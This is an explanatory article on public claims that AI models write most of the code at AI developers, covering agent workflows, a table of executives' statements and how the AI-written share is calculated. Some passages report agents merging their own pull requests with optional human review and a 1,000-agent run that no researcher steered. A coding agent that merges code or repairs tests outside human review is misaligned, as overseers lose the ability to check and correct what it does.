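# Claims that AI writes nearly all the code inside AI developers

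## How code gets written and accepted at an AI developer

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT. Their staff also write software, including the apps that customers use, the systems that keep thousands of chips busy during training, and the programs that test a new model before release. Since 2025 the developers have handed more and more of the coding to their own models, and some have published the share of code that their models write. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company accepted into its shared codebase. A company calculates this AI-written share by dividing the lines it credits to a model by all the lines it counts.

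Anthropic still employs engineers, and they are still busy all day, because writing code is only one of the steps in getting a change into working software. According to Anthropic, Claude now writes most of the code that engineers used to type, and the engineers direct and review its work.

### One change, from request to merge

Engineers keep their shared code in a repository, which stores every file and the history of its changes. Everyone builds on a version called the main branch, which engineers usually don't edit directly. An engineer instead makes a separate branch, saves edits there in batches called commits, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add those changes to the shared code after checks and review. Accepting the changes is called merging. This routine is older than language models. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, lists the same steps for any change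 in its manual page *About pull requests*: branch, commit, open the request, discuss and revise, merge.

When a model is involved, the process still starts with a person's goal. Anthropic's examples of the tasks its staff receive include a narrow one, repairing an export button, and an open-ended one, finding out why a network slows down under heavy load. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes this stage at OpenAI, where a small team began building an internal product in August 2025 without typing any of its code. The team's engineers decide what to work on next, turn user feedback into criteria that the finished work must meet, and describe the task in a prompt.

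The prompt goes to a coding agent, which is a language model in software that lets it read and edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. Anthropic's agent is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that without tools, the model can only answer with text. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions the model requests and returns each result to it. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly defines an agent as a model plus instructions and tools in a program that can execute tasks.

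Anthropic's documentation illustrates the loop with a user's request to fix the failing tests for one file. Tests are short programs that programmers write to check whether other code behaves as it should. The agent first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the file and the matching test file. After it edits the file and runs the tests again, all three pass. The loop ends when the model returns an answer that requests no further action.

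When a company says that AI writes its code, "writing" refers to the edit an agent makes between reading and testing. The agent also does the reading and testing, but neither adds a line to the codebase. On a harder task, the agent may repeat this cycle dozens of times, and the final change may still be only a few lines long.

An intervention is a point during a task at which a person corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent. In Claude Code, a person can intervene at any moment by pressing a key to stop the agent or by typing a message while it works, which reaches the model before its next step. The person also chooses how much the agent may do without asking. In one setting, Claude Code requests approval before every file edit and command, so an engineer can supervise closely without writing any of the code. In another, an automatic classifier screens most actions and blocks the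 risky ones.

In such a session, the person mostly decides what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, nearly all of them by people outside the company. It distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). People made most of the planning decisions, and the agent made most of the execution decisions.

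Once the edits look right, the agent or the engineer commits them and opens the pull request. By default, Claude Code adds a line to both the commit and the pull request naming the model as a contributor, though users can switch this off. Automatic checks, known as continuous integration (CI), then run on the proposed change. They typically build the software, which turns the source files into a working program, then rerun the tests and scan for security flaws.

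Reviewers look at the diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, and comment on particular lines. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it can merge. The author, whether a person or an agent, answers the comments and revises the change. A repository's owners can require certain checks and approvals before a change can be merged.

Companies, and teams within them, differ over who accepts new code. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a product page for customers, says that people decide what code ships. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI leaves more to the agent, which reviews its own changes, asks other agents for more reviews and responds to their comments until they have no more objections. People may review a pull request but do not have to, and the agents often merge their own work. Given one prompt about a bug, Codex can reproduce the fault, record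 a video of it, write a fix, operate the app to confirm the fix works, record a second video, open the pull request, repair any build failures and merge. It turns to a person only when judgement is needed.

Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on how the team built that repository and that others should not expect the same without a similar investment. The team grew from three engineers to seven and started from an empty repository, so it had no older code to break. The team's practice is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI accepts changes to the code that trains its models.

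### The kinds of code

Not all the code an agent writes goes through this whole process. Production code is merged code that products or internal systems run on, unlike scripts that someone uses once. At an AI developer, it includes much more than the chatbot. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in 2025, illustrates the range with chapters on data infrastructure, product development, security engineering, inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and data science.

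Product code, the most familiar kind, includes the apps, the coding agents and the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Infrastructure code runs underneath it, assigning chips to jobs, moving and storing data, and raising an alarm when a machine fails. Engineers usually merge both kinds into a shared codebase, because many people depend on the code and it must keep working after its author has moved on.

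Even a product's repository holds much that a layman would not call code. Lopopolo writes that the agents on the OpenAI project produced the application and its tests, along with settings for the automatic checks, release tools, documentation, a history of design decisions, files that define monitoring dashboards, and scripts that manage the repository. The team's total of about a million lines includes the documentation.

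Training and research code sets an AI developer apart from other software companies. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and an evaluation is a test that measures what the model can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how an improvement reaches a model. Researchers design it, write evaluations to judge it, write the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and build successful ideas into a core training run. Almost every step involves code, but only some of that code lasts. The training system and the standard evaluations are shared, so changes to them normally go through a pull request. A failed experiment may leave nothing in the shared code.

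Much of the rest consists of one-off scripts, which are short programs written for a single job, such as one experiment or one plot, and usually not merged. AI developers produce many of them because researchers often answer a question about a training run with twenty lines of code and a chart. These scripts were also among the first work that staff gave to the models. Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said that "throwaway" debugging or research code went straight to Claude, while conceptually difficult work and design problems did not. The study also found that the pre-training team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training, used Claude heavily to run extra experiments, and that the safety teams often used it to visualize their data.

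Counts of AI-written code differ in whether they include such scripts. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% covers only lines the company merged to production, while its leaders' public estimates also include scripts and experimental code.

Some code comes from ordinary tools, which have generated files for decades without a language model. One program reads a database's layout and writes the code other programs need to use it. Another records the exact version of every outside library a project relies on, which can take thousands of lines. Engineers commonly merge these files with the change that required them, so they end up in the production codebase among the lines that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude, although nobody typed them.

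### From pasted snippets to teams of agents

Anthropic recalls that in its first years, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any technology company. In 2023 they began to use chatbots for parts of the job. An engineer would ask for a short piece of code, copy the answer into a text editor and run it. If it failed, the engineer gave the chatbot the error message. The model could use only what the engineer had pasted into the conversation, and the engineer did everything except draft the snippet. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines while a programmer types, removed the need for copying but proposed changes only within a single file.

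The way engineers used AI to write code changed sharply once the model could open files and run programs itself. Anthropic released Claude Code, which can do both, as a research preview in February 2025. The difference is clearest in changes that affect several parts of a program. Anthropic's *Introduction to agentic coding* gives the example of adding a login system, for which a programmer may have to alter the code that handles page requests, the database structure, the documentation and the tests, and keep them all consistent. An engineer using a chatbot had to keep track of these changes and paste in each piece, whereas an agent can make them all and then run the tests.

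The early agents needed frequent direction. For its 2025 study, Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts of its employees' Claude Code sessions from February and August of that year. In February, the longest unbroken chain of actions (such as editing a file or running a command) in a session averaged about ten. By August it averaged about 21, and the number of messages from the employee in each session had fallen from about six to about four.

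Lopopolo reports that by early 2026 Codex regularly worked on a single task for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. Agents had also begun to start other agents, called subagents, and hand them parts of a job. In Claude Code, a subagent has its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. It returns a summary when it finishes, so the details of its work do not crowd out the main task. By August 2026, a growing number of OpenAI researchers had four or more agents running at once, counting subagents. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

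The largest published case so far used a thousand agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave them 60 mathematical statements to prove, ending with Fermat's Last Theorem, along with the necessary definitions and 47 results from an earlier proof. A lead agent was instructed to split up the problem and assign the parts to the other 999. No researcher steered the agents during the 28.7-hour run.

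Each change still followed a path that any programmer would recognize. Every agent had its own branch and could open merge requests (also called pull requests) into a shared main branch, where an automatic grader checked the proofs. Martin calls this a toy experiment, and the task suited automatic acceptance unusually well. The agents wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the grader could establish that a submission was correct. Tests for a product or a training system can't guarantee this, because they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

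## What the developers have said, and whom each statement covers

Public statements about the share of an AI developer's code written by its models range from 65% to 100%. Much of the difference comes from which group each speaker was describing. In January 2026, an Anthropic engineer truthfully said that a model wrote all of his code, while the figure for the whole company was well below 100%.

Most of the statements come from Anthropic's executives and engineers, who made them on stage, in podcasts and in posts on X. Few speakers explained what they had counted. The table sorts the main statements by the group they cover, from one person to a whole company.

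| Group covered | Speaker and date | Share stated |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Boris Cherny, Anthropic, January 2026 | 100% |
| One person | roon, OpenAI, January 2026 | 100% |
| One product, Claude Code | Anthropic spokesperson, January 2026 | about 90% |
| One product, Claude Code | Boris Cherny, June 2026 | 100% |
| One new internal product | Lopopolo, OpenAI, 2026 | 100% |
| One product engineering team | Cat Wu, Anthropic, 2026 | 65% of pull requests, through one internal tool |
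| One platform team of about 200 | Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic, October 2026 | all |
| Most Anthropic products | Mike Krieger, Anthropic, February 2026 | "effectively 100%" |
| Many Anthropic teams | Dario Amodei, Anthropic, October 2025 | 90% |
| All of Anthropic | Dario Amodei, September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" |
| All of Anthropic | Boris Cherny, January 2026 | "pretty much 100%" |
| All of Anthropic | Anthropic spokesperson, January 2026 | 70% to 90% |
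| All of Anthropic | Krishna Rao, Anthropic, May 2026 | "90%-plus" |
| All of Anthropic | Company report, June 2026 | more than 80% of merged code |
| All of Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, October 2026 | over 75% of production code |

### One person's code

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X in reply to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, "For me personally, it has been 100% for two+ months now." He added that he did not make even small edits by hand, and that he had shipped 22 pull requests the previous day and 27 the day before that, "each one 100% written by Claude" (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, Fortune).

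An OpenAI researcher who posts on X under the pseudonym roon gave much the same answer when someone asked what share of his own code AI writes: "100%, I don't write code anymore." He was glad of it, and called programming a "requisite pain" for anyone who wanted computers to do useful things.

People know whether they have typed any code lately, so neither man had to decide which files to count or how to credit a line to a model. But neither is a typical engineer. Cherny leads the product he was describing and uses it on an unusual scale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, reports that Cherny was managing a few hundred agents on the morning of a conference talk in June, and that on some days he manages thousands or tens of thousands. Nolan also points out that people in the industry have reasons to talk up their own tools.

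Several people seem to have stopped writing code by hand at about the time Claude Opus 4.5 arrived. Cherny credited that model in January, and it was Anthropic's best in November 2025. He said in June that he had not written a line by hand in about eight months, which puts the change around October 2025. Anthropic quotes an unnamed employee who, as of May 2026, had written no code for about five months, which puts that change around December.

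At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some of the company's engineers no longer wrote code themselves and instead edited what the models produced. His statement covers only some of the engineers, although he had good reason to make a broader claim if he could.

### One product or one team

Anthropic's staff give figures most often for Claude Code. In January 2026 a company spokesperson told Fortune that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. In June Cherny told a Fortune conference, "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code." Neither speaker explained the number. The share may well have risen in those five months, since Anthropic's models improved, or the gap may only reflect the difference between a spokesperson's answer to a reporter and a remark on a stage.

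The phrase is also easy to misread. Claude Code is a harness, so agents that write its code are changing the software around the model. The model itself consists of numbers that are set during a training run rather than written line by line by a person or an AI.

Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic Labs, made a wider claim at the Cisco AI Summit on 3 February 2026: "Right now for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing." ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* also quotes a shorter version from the same conversation, "Claude is now writing Claude".

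The longer sentence is worded much more carefully. It covers most of Anthropic's products, but not the code the company uses to train and test its models. "Effectively" allows for the occasional human edit. Krieger also said Anthropic had built "scaffolds" that let its staff trust the code, including a Claude reviewer that lists security flaws in his own pull requests and suggests ways to restructure the code.

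*Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude Tag lands 65% of the pull requests of one product engineering team, led by Cat Wu, the head of product for Claude Code. Claude Tag is an agent that works inside the chat program Slack. Several colleagues can direct it in one conversation, and it can follow standing instructions, such as preparing a fix whenever someone reports a bug. The 65% figure dates from the summer of 2026 and covers only this tool's work, so comparing it with Krieger's figure doesn't show that Anthropic's use of AI fell.

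Wu's team still uses Claude Code for complex tasks that need close attention from an engineer. The 65% excludes pull requests from that work, so models probably write a good deal more than 65% of the team's pull requests. Cherny gave the same number in June 2026, but as a share of the product team's new code. Pull requests vary widely in size, so 65% of them could contain far more or far less than 65% of the code.

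In one of the most recent statements, Katelyn Lesse, who heads platform engineering at Anthropic, said on 20 October 2026 that Claude writes all the code her team uses to build and maintain its systems. She was speaking at ObservabilityCON, a conference held by the software company Grafana Labs. The team had about 200 people that summer, according to *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the talk.

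This claim is stronger than the same percentage would be for a prototype, because other people's software depends on the team's work. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, Lesse says the platform includes both the interface that outside developers build on and the infrastructure that runs Anthropic's own products. A fault there could affect thousands of customers at once.

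Lesse's engineers still design the systems and verify the results. When they moved a large codebase from Python to Rust, agents did most of the detailed work, but the engineers designed the checks that would show whether the finished version behaved as it should. According to 杨, Anthropic lets agents repair tests without human involvement but was still considering how to let them change the codebase directly, and its engineering managers were cautious about it. So Claude can write every line of this team's code while people still control what enters the codebase.

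OpenAI's accounts of its own work are similarly narrow. Lopopolo's team typed none of the code for its internal product, so AI wrote 100% of it. OpenAI has also said that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself, but the share of code the model wrote can't be calculated from that statement.

The closest Meta has come to giving a figure is a forecast by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who predicted in April 2025 that within about a year "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" on one project. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), an NPR report, sets this beside Amodei's forecast of 90%, but the two forecasts are about different things. Development usually includes design and testing as well as writing code, so a model could write nearly all the lines and still do only half of the development.

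### A whole company

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Its president, Mike Froman, had asked how AI would affect jobs, and Amodei took programming as his example because AI was making the most progress there. He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all of the code". The quotations are from the official transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

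Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He could have meant Anthropic's, all AI developers' or the whole world's, which would be very different predictions. He expected AI to be writing 90% of the code by September 2025 at the latest, but said only that it "may" be writing "essentially all" of it by March 2026, a qualifier that people often omit when they repeat the prediction.

Amodei also said that a programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, decide the overall design, fit new code to existing code and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they had such work to do. He thought AI systems would eventually take over these "little islands" too.

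In September 2025, when the six months were up, he applied the prediction to his own company, saying that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He complained that people had thought the prediction false "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, collects this remark and others. His range is wide, since the share written by people and ordinary tools is three times as large at 70% as at 90%.

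On 15 October 2025, at the software company Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference, Amodei told its chief executive, Marc Benioff, that some people thought his prediction had been wrong. But he said it was "absolutely true" "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with". When Benioff began to restate this as a claim about 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

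That correction means the company-wide figure could be much lower than 90%. If AI wrote 90% of the code on teams that produced half of Anthropic's code, and 30% on the other teams, the company-wide figure would be 60%. It would still be true that many teams had reached 90%.

Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, Redwood Research estimated that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the average for merged code was nearer 50%. If so, the prediction had failed on its original schedule. Redwood Research put the share closer to 90% when it included useful code that nobody merges, such as one-off scripts. These are an outsider's estimates, published without data, but they fit Amodei's own correction better than his first answer.

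Other people from Anthropic spoke with varying care that autumn. At the same Dreamforce, a speaker apparently from Anthropic said without qualification that Claude wrote "90% of the code we write today", according to an automatic transcript from Salesforce. An Anthropic employee made the same claim at The Curve, an AI conference. Redwood Research considers the claim plainly false.

Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was more cautious. In the NPR report of October 2025, he said that "most code is written by Claude Code" but would not give a percentage because the company was "still working on the science" of a precise number. Since he did not yet have a figure he trusted, it is unclear how the others arrived at theirs.

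By January 2026 that caution had gone. In a post about his own code, Cherny also said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of Anthropic. The company's spokesperson gave Nolan a range of 70% to 90% for the same group. The spokesperson's answer deserves more weight because it was an official reply to a direct question and was less flattering to the company. Amodei had given the same range four months earlier. That range is wide enough to hide a real increase, but Anthropic's official account hadn't changed, even though individual engineers were reporting that they had stopped writing code by hand.

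Two weeks later, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei again said that the prediction had come true. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had argued that the number of lines AI writes is a poor guide to productivity, because compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that computers run. Amodei agreed. He said that AI was writing 90% of the code "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers, but he called this "a very weak criterion".

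He then laid out a series of stronger ones:

- The model writes all the lines of code.
- It does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from beginning to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
- It does all of today's tasks.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He thought critics had mistaken the prediction about lines of code for a prediction about jobs, which is a fair complaint about some of them. But he no longer mentioned that the figure applied to many teams, not all of them, and it matched only the top of the range his company's spokesperson had just given.

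Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, gave a slightly higher figure. On the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Krishna Rao*, 13 May 2026), he discussed how the company buys and allocates computing power and, according to TechSpot, said that Claude writes "90%-plus" of Anthropic's code.

Three weeks later, on 4 June 2026, Anthropic published the report *When AI builds itself*, which put the AI-written share of its code at more than 80% as of May. The company had now given two numbers for roughly the same time, and the higher one also counts code that is never merged. Anthropic adds that the AI-written share was in the "low single digits" before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

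This is the most useful of Anthropic's statements because it gives a date and a unit and says which code is included. Eight months earlier, Redwood Research had urged the company to publish the number in an official document and explain what it had measured. But "more than 80%" is a lower bound, so readers cannot tell how far above 80% the true figure was.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has also given a laboratory-wide figure, saying in October 2026 that AI wrote over 75% of its production code. Like Anthropic's June figure, this excludes unmerged code, so the two figures are the most comparable of all these statements, although the companies may attribute lines differently. Google DeepMind did not present its figure as a sign that research had sped up sharply. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration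 of AI R&D".

DeepMind's figure is easy to confuse with the one for all of Google, most of whose software has little to do with building AI models. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of new code across Google, up from 50% in the autumn of 2025. The Decoder also cites a Business Insider report that some DeepMind employees are allowed to use Claude Code, so the model writing the code isn't necessarily Google's own.

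### How the headlines widened the claims

Most people who know these figures have seen them in a headline, and headlines have often left out which group a figure covers. The exchange with Benioff is the clearest case. Four days later, The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, ran *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025). In India, The Hans India reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code* that Claude wrote around 90% of the firm's code. Both attributed to Amodei the claim he had narrowed when Benioff repeated it to him.

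The opening sentence of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* limits the headline's claim to "most teams", but Amodei had said "many". A minority of teams can still be many, so if Redwood Research was right that only a minority had reached 90%, Amodei's statement was true and the article's was false.

Redwood Research mainly blames Amodei. He first said that the prediction was "absolutely true" and never clearly withdrew that statement, so Redwood thinks journalists acted reasonably in reporting it. It concedes that anyone who studied the whole exchange could reach a nearly correct understanding. Reporters could have used the correction, and adding "on many teams" would not have made a headline much longer. But a chief executive who makes a sweeping claim and then qualifies it in half a sentence can expect newspapers to print the claim without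 the qualification.

In a January 2026 headline, Fortune accurately reported that top engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all of "their code", meaning the engineers' own. But the article's web address reads as a claim about both companies, and people who saw only the link would have missed the spokesperson's range of 70% to 90% further down in the article.

Other headlines changed both the group and the kind of code. ITPro's headline describes Claude as "essentially writing itself", although Krieger's figure was for most of Anthropic's products. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* goes further, since "the code behind Claude" suggests the systems that train the model. The article relies on Amodei's remark from Dreamforce and on Cherny's statement that Claude wrote every line he shipped in December 2025. Neither man had mentioned training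 code specifically, and Cherny was describing only his own code.

The June 2026 report received similar treatment, even though Anthropic had stated its figure with some care. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* correctly states in its first paragraph that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, but the headline describes that code as Claude's own. The codebase includes the company's apps and infrastructure, along with any training code its staff have merged, and Anthropic's figure doesn't show how much of each part Claude wrote.

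## How the AI-written share is calculated

A newspaper that printed "80%" for Anthropic in June 2026 and a rival that printed "90%" could both have been right, because the two figures came from different counts. Both are fractions of the same form:

AI-written share = lines credited to a model ÷ all lines counted

To calculate the AI-written share, a company has to choose a unit of measurement, decide which code to count, and decide whether to credit each line to AI or a person. Any of these choices can change the result by ten percentage points or more, even if the code is the same.

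### Lines, characters or pull requests

Most developers count lines because the software that stores their code already tracks them. But a line can hold a dense formula or a single closing bracket, and an agent that adds many comments and small tests will produce more lines than an engineer who writes tersely. Anthropic offers its business customers a dashboard that estimates how much of their merged code came from Claude Code. Under Anthropic's published rules for the dashboard, a line must have more than three characters to count, and lines that contain only brackets or trivial punctuation don't count.

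The dashboard also shows the percentage of merged pull requests that contain at least one line of Claude's code. If a team merges ten pull requests of 100 lines each, and Claude wrote one line in each, this percentage is 100%, although Claude wrote 1% of the lines.

Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) reported in *AI in software engineering at Google* that the company's autocomplete tool supplied 50% of code characters. They divided the number of characters that engineers accepted from the tool by the total that engineers accepted or typed. The calculation excluded pasted text, although programmers paste a great deal.

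*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same four weeks of March 2025, the share was 70.6% without pasted text and 28.7% with it, even though the second figure excluded very long pastes and whole files. Together these figures imply that, of every 100 characters, about 29 came from the tool, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. By the 2024 rule, which leaves out pasted text, the share at Google rose from 50% in 2024 to about 71% in 2025. Comparing the 50% with the 28.7% would wrongly suggest that Google's engineers had started to use the tool less.

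Google took these counts in the editor, before review, and they cover a tool that suggests a few words or lines at a time, so they are weak evidence of how much code Google's agents write today. Editor counts also differ from counts of merged code because people throw away much of what they accept. Anthropic's dashboard also has an editor count, "lines of code accepted", which still includes a line if the engineer later deletes it.

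### Which code to count

The developers' figures mostly describe new code. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is for the code it was merging as of May 2026. The AI-written share of its entire codebase would almost certainly be lower, since engineers wrote nearly all of its pre-2025 code. Even for new code, the company must decide whether to count one-off scripts and files produced by ordinary tools.

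In an invented example, a team merges 10,000 lines of code in one month. It credits 6,000 to its coding agent. Engineers typed 1,500, and ordinary tools produced the other 2,500, mostly in files that record the versions of outside libraries. The agent's share is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%.

One of the engineers objects that nobody wrote the library files, so they shouldn't count against the agent. Without them, the agent's share is 6,000 out of 7,500 lines, or 80%. A researcher on the team then points out that this count leaves out 12,000 lines of one-off scripts from that month, 11,500 of which the agent wrote. Including those raises its share to 17,500 out of 19,500, or about 90%.

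| Code counted | Agent's lines | All lines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged code | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Merged code without tool-made files | 6,000 | 7,500 | 80% |
| Merged code without tool-made files, plus scripts | 17,500 | 19,500 | 90% |
| All merged code, plus scripts | 17,500 | 22,000 | 80% |

All four figures are correct, so the team's manager could say that AI writes 90% of its code while a sceptic puts the share at 60%. Two of the figures are 80%, so teams that report the same share may have counted quite different things.

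The share can also rise while people type as much as ever. In the second row, the engineers type 1,500 lines a month and the agent writes 6,000, so the AI-written share is 80%. If the engineers keep typing 1,500 lines and the agent's output grows to 13,500, the share rises to 90%. It would also reach 90% if the agent's output stayed at 6,000 and the engineers cut their typing to about 670 lines, so readers can't tell from the percentage alone which change happened.

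Unlike most software companies, AI developers have to decide whether to count code that models write during training. They train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a huge number of tasks and a grader scores the results. Many of the tasks are programming exercises, so a model in training can write far more code than the whole staff. Counting that code would push the share close to 100%, which wouldn't reflect how the company builds software. In his October 2025 Redwood Research post about Anthropic's code, Ryan Greenblatt leaves it out, along with other material that models generate as training data. But he counts the code an agent writes to set up a new training exercise if an employee might otherwise have done that work.

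### Who gets the credit for a line

An engineer who has stopped typing code can credit every line to the model without any calculation, but a company with thousands of changes a week needs an automatic procedure. One simple method would be to credit the model with every line in commits that carry the label Claude Code adds by default. This would wrongly include any lines the engineer had typed in those commits, and it would miss AI-written code from engineers who had switched the label off.

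Anthropic's customer dashboard instead compares the text of the code. When a pull request merges, the dashboard checks the added lines against what Claude wrote in Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after. Before comparing, it trims spacing, standardizes quotation marks and converts everything to lowercase so that small formatting differences don't prevent a match. It skips library lists, build output and other files that tools generate.

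Anthropic does not say that it measures its own code this way. The rules are still useful as a detailed example of how to attribute code, because any company that does so has to deal with the same awkward cases.

The most common unclear case is a line that Claude wrote and a person then changed. Under the dashboard's rule, Claude loses credit for the code if a developer changes more than 20% of it, and otherwise keeps it. This is reasonable on average, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. An engineer might save a training run from failing by correcting one digit in a setting, and the line would still count as Claude's. If another engineer rewrote a quarter of a routine function, Claude would get no credit for it, even though most of the text was still Claude's.

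Moved code is a bigger problem because a diff often shows a moved line as a deletion in the old place and an addition in the new one. An editing tool at Google displayed moved code this way until Tabachnyk and colleagues gave moves their own label to help engineers review edits faster. A program that looks only at added lines could credit an agent with code that a person wrote years earlier. Suppose that 1,000 of the 6,000 lines credited to the invented team's agent were old lines it had moved to a new file. Without them, its share of the merged code would be 5,000 out of 9,000 lines, or 56% instead of 60%.

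There is no obviously right way to count rewritten code. Katelyn Lesse's team at Anthropic converted a codebase from Python to Rust, and a line count would attribute most of the Rust code to agents. But the new code had to behave like the old code, and somebody had already worked out what that behaviour should be. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent changes a name that appears in 500 files. The agent does produce 500 new lines, but an engineer could have produced them with an ordinary search-and-replace tool.

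Other gaps reduce the model's calculated share. If an engineer copies an answer from a chat window, there is no Claude Code session for the program to match. The dashboard also misses work the agent did more than 21 days before the merge, and anything customers did through the separate interface for software developers or other companies' tools. If the invented team's system had missed 500 of the agent's lines and counted them as typed, the true share would be 65%. Anthropic describes the dashboard's totals as a deliberate underestimate. That is probably right for most customers, though a team whose agents mostly move old code around could get a figure that is too high.

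Anthropic has used this kind of data to describe its own work. *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, which announced the dashboard in January 2026, puts the share of code "written with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% across the company's teams. A spokesperson gave Fortune the same range that month. The dashboard uses "assisted" for lines that match Claude's output, so "assistance" may mean nearly the same here as "written by Claude". In ordinary English, the word is much broader and would also cover a function that an engineer wrote and asked Claude to check.

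The range may reflect uncertainty about a single company-wide figure, or it may mean that some teams were at 70% and others at 90%. The phrase "across teams" suggests the second. In that case, the company-wide share in January was below 90%, because it is an average of the teams' shares.

### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's most detailed published definition of the AI-written share of its own code is in a footnote to its June 2026 report. The footnote describes the figure of more than 80% as "the share of lines merged to production that can be attributed to Claude". Anthropic therefore counts lines of code, includes only those merged to production, and credits Claude only with those its attribution system can trace to it.

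Anthropic calls this measure conservative for two reasons. Its attribution system misses some of the lines that Claude wrote, so they aren't counted as Claude's. The total also includes automatically generated code and other material that nobody typed, none of which is attributed to Claude, and this lowers Claude's share. The dashboard for Anthropic's customers is less strict in this respect because it leaves out generated files.

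The remainder, under 20%, is therefore not the share that people typed. In the invented team's first count, 40% of the lines did not come from the agent, but people had typed only 15%.

The footnote attributes the leaders' higher estimates, of 90% or more, to the scripts and experimental code they include. Some arithmetic shows how little it takes to close the gap. Suppose that the measured share is exactly 80%, so that Claude has 80 of every 100 merged lines:

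- If ordinary tools made 11 of the other 20 lines, Claude wrote 80 of the 89 lines that a person or a model wrote, which is 90%.
- If the attribution system missed 10 of Claude's lines, Claude wrote 90 of the 100.
- If the staff also produced 100 lines of scripts for every 100 lines they merged, and Claude wrote all the scripts, its share of everything would be 180 out of 200, again 90%.

Any one of these would make the leaders' 90% compatible with the measured figure, and all three are probably true to some extent. The 90% is still an estimate, because Anthropic has not published the size of the gaps, the number of generated lines or a count of the scripts.

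It is a little less certain that the measured figure is conservative overall. Anthropic's two reasons are sound, but the footnote has no rule for code that Claude moved or that a person lightly edited, and both could raise the figure. These effects would have to be fairly large to outweigh those of the generated files and missed lines.

Anthropic's starting figure, in the low single digits before February 2025, may be too low. Engineers were already pasting in snippets from chatbots, and a system that traces lines to agent sessions would not count them. If Anthropic's system works that way, Claude's real share in 2024 was higher than the company reports, and a small part of the later rise came from better tracking.

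This definition also puts a ceiling on the share. If ordinary tools produce 12% of merged lines, Claude's share can't exceed 88%, even if engineers write no code themselves. For the invented team, the ceiling is 75%. Readers may therefore be wrong to expect the published figure to climb towards 100% as Claude takes over.

News reports have conflated the two figures. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the leaders' estimate in its headline but the measured share only in the article, so someone who reads just the headline would mistake the estimate for a measured result.

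The ceiling also makes it hard to compare companies. Google DeepMind's figure for production code, over 75%, is about five points below Anthropic's. In the invented example, the treatment of generated files alone made a 20-point difference. Unless both companies publish their rules, outsiders can't tell which relies more on AI to write code.

### Greenblatt's estimate for October 2025

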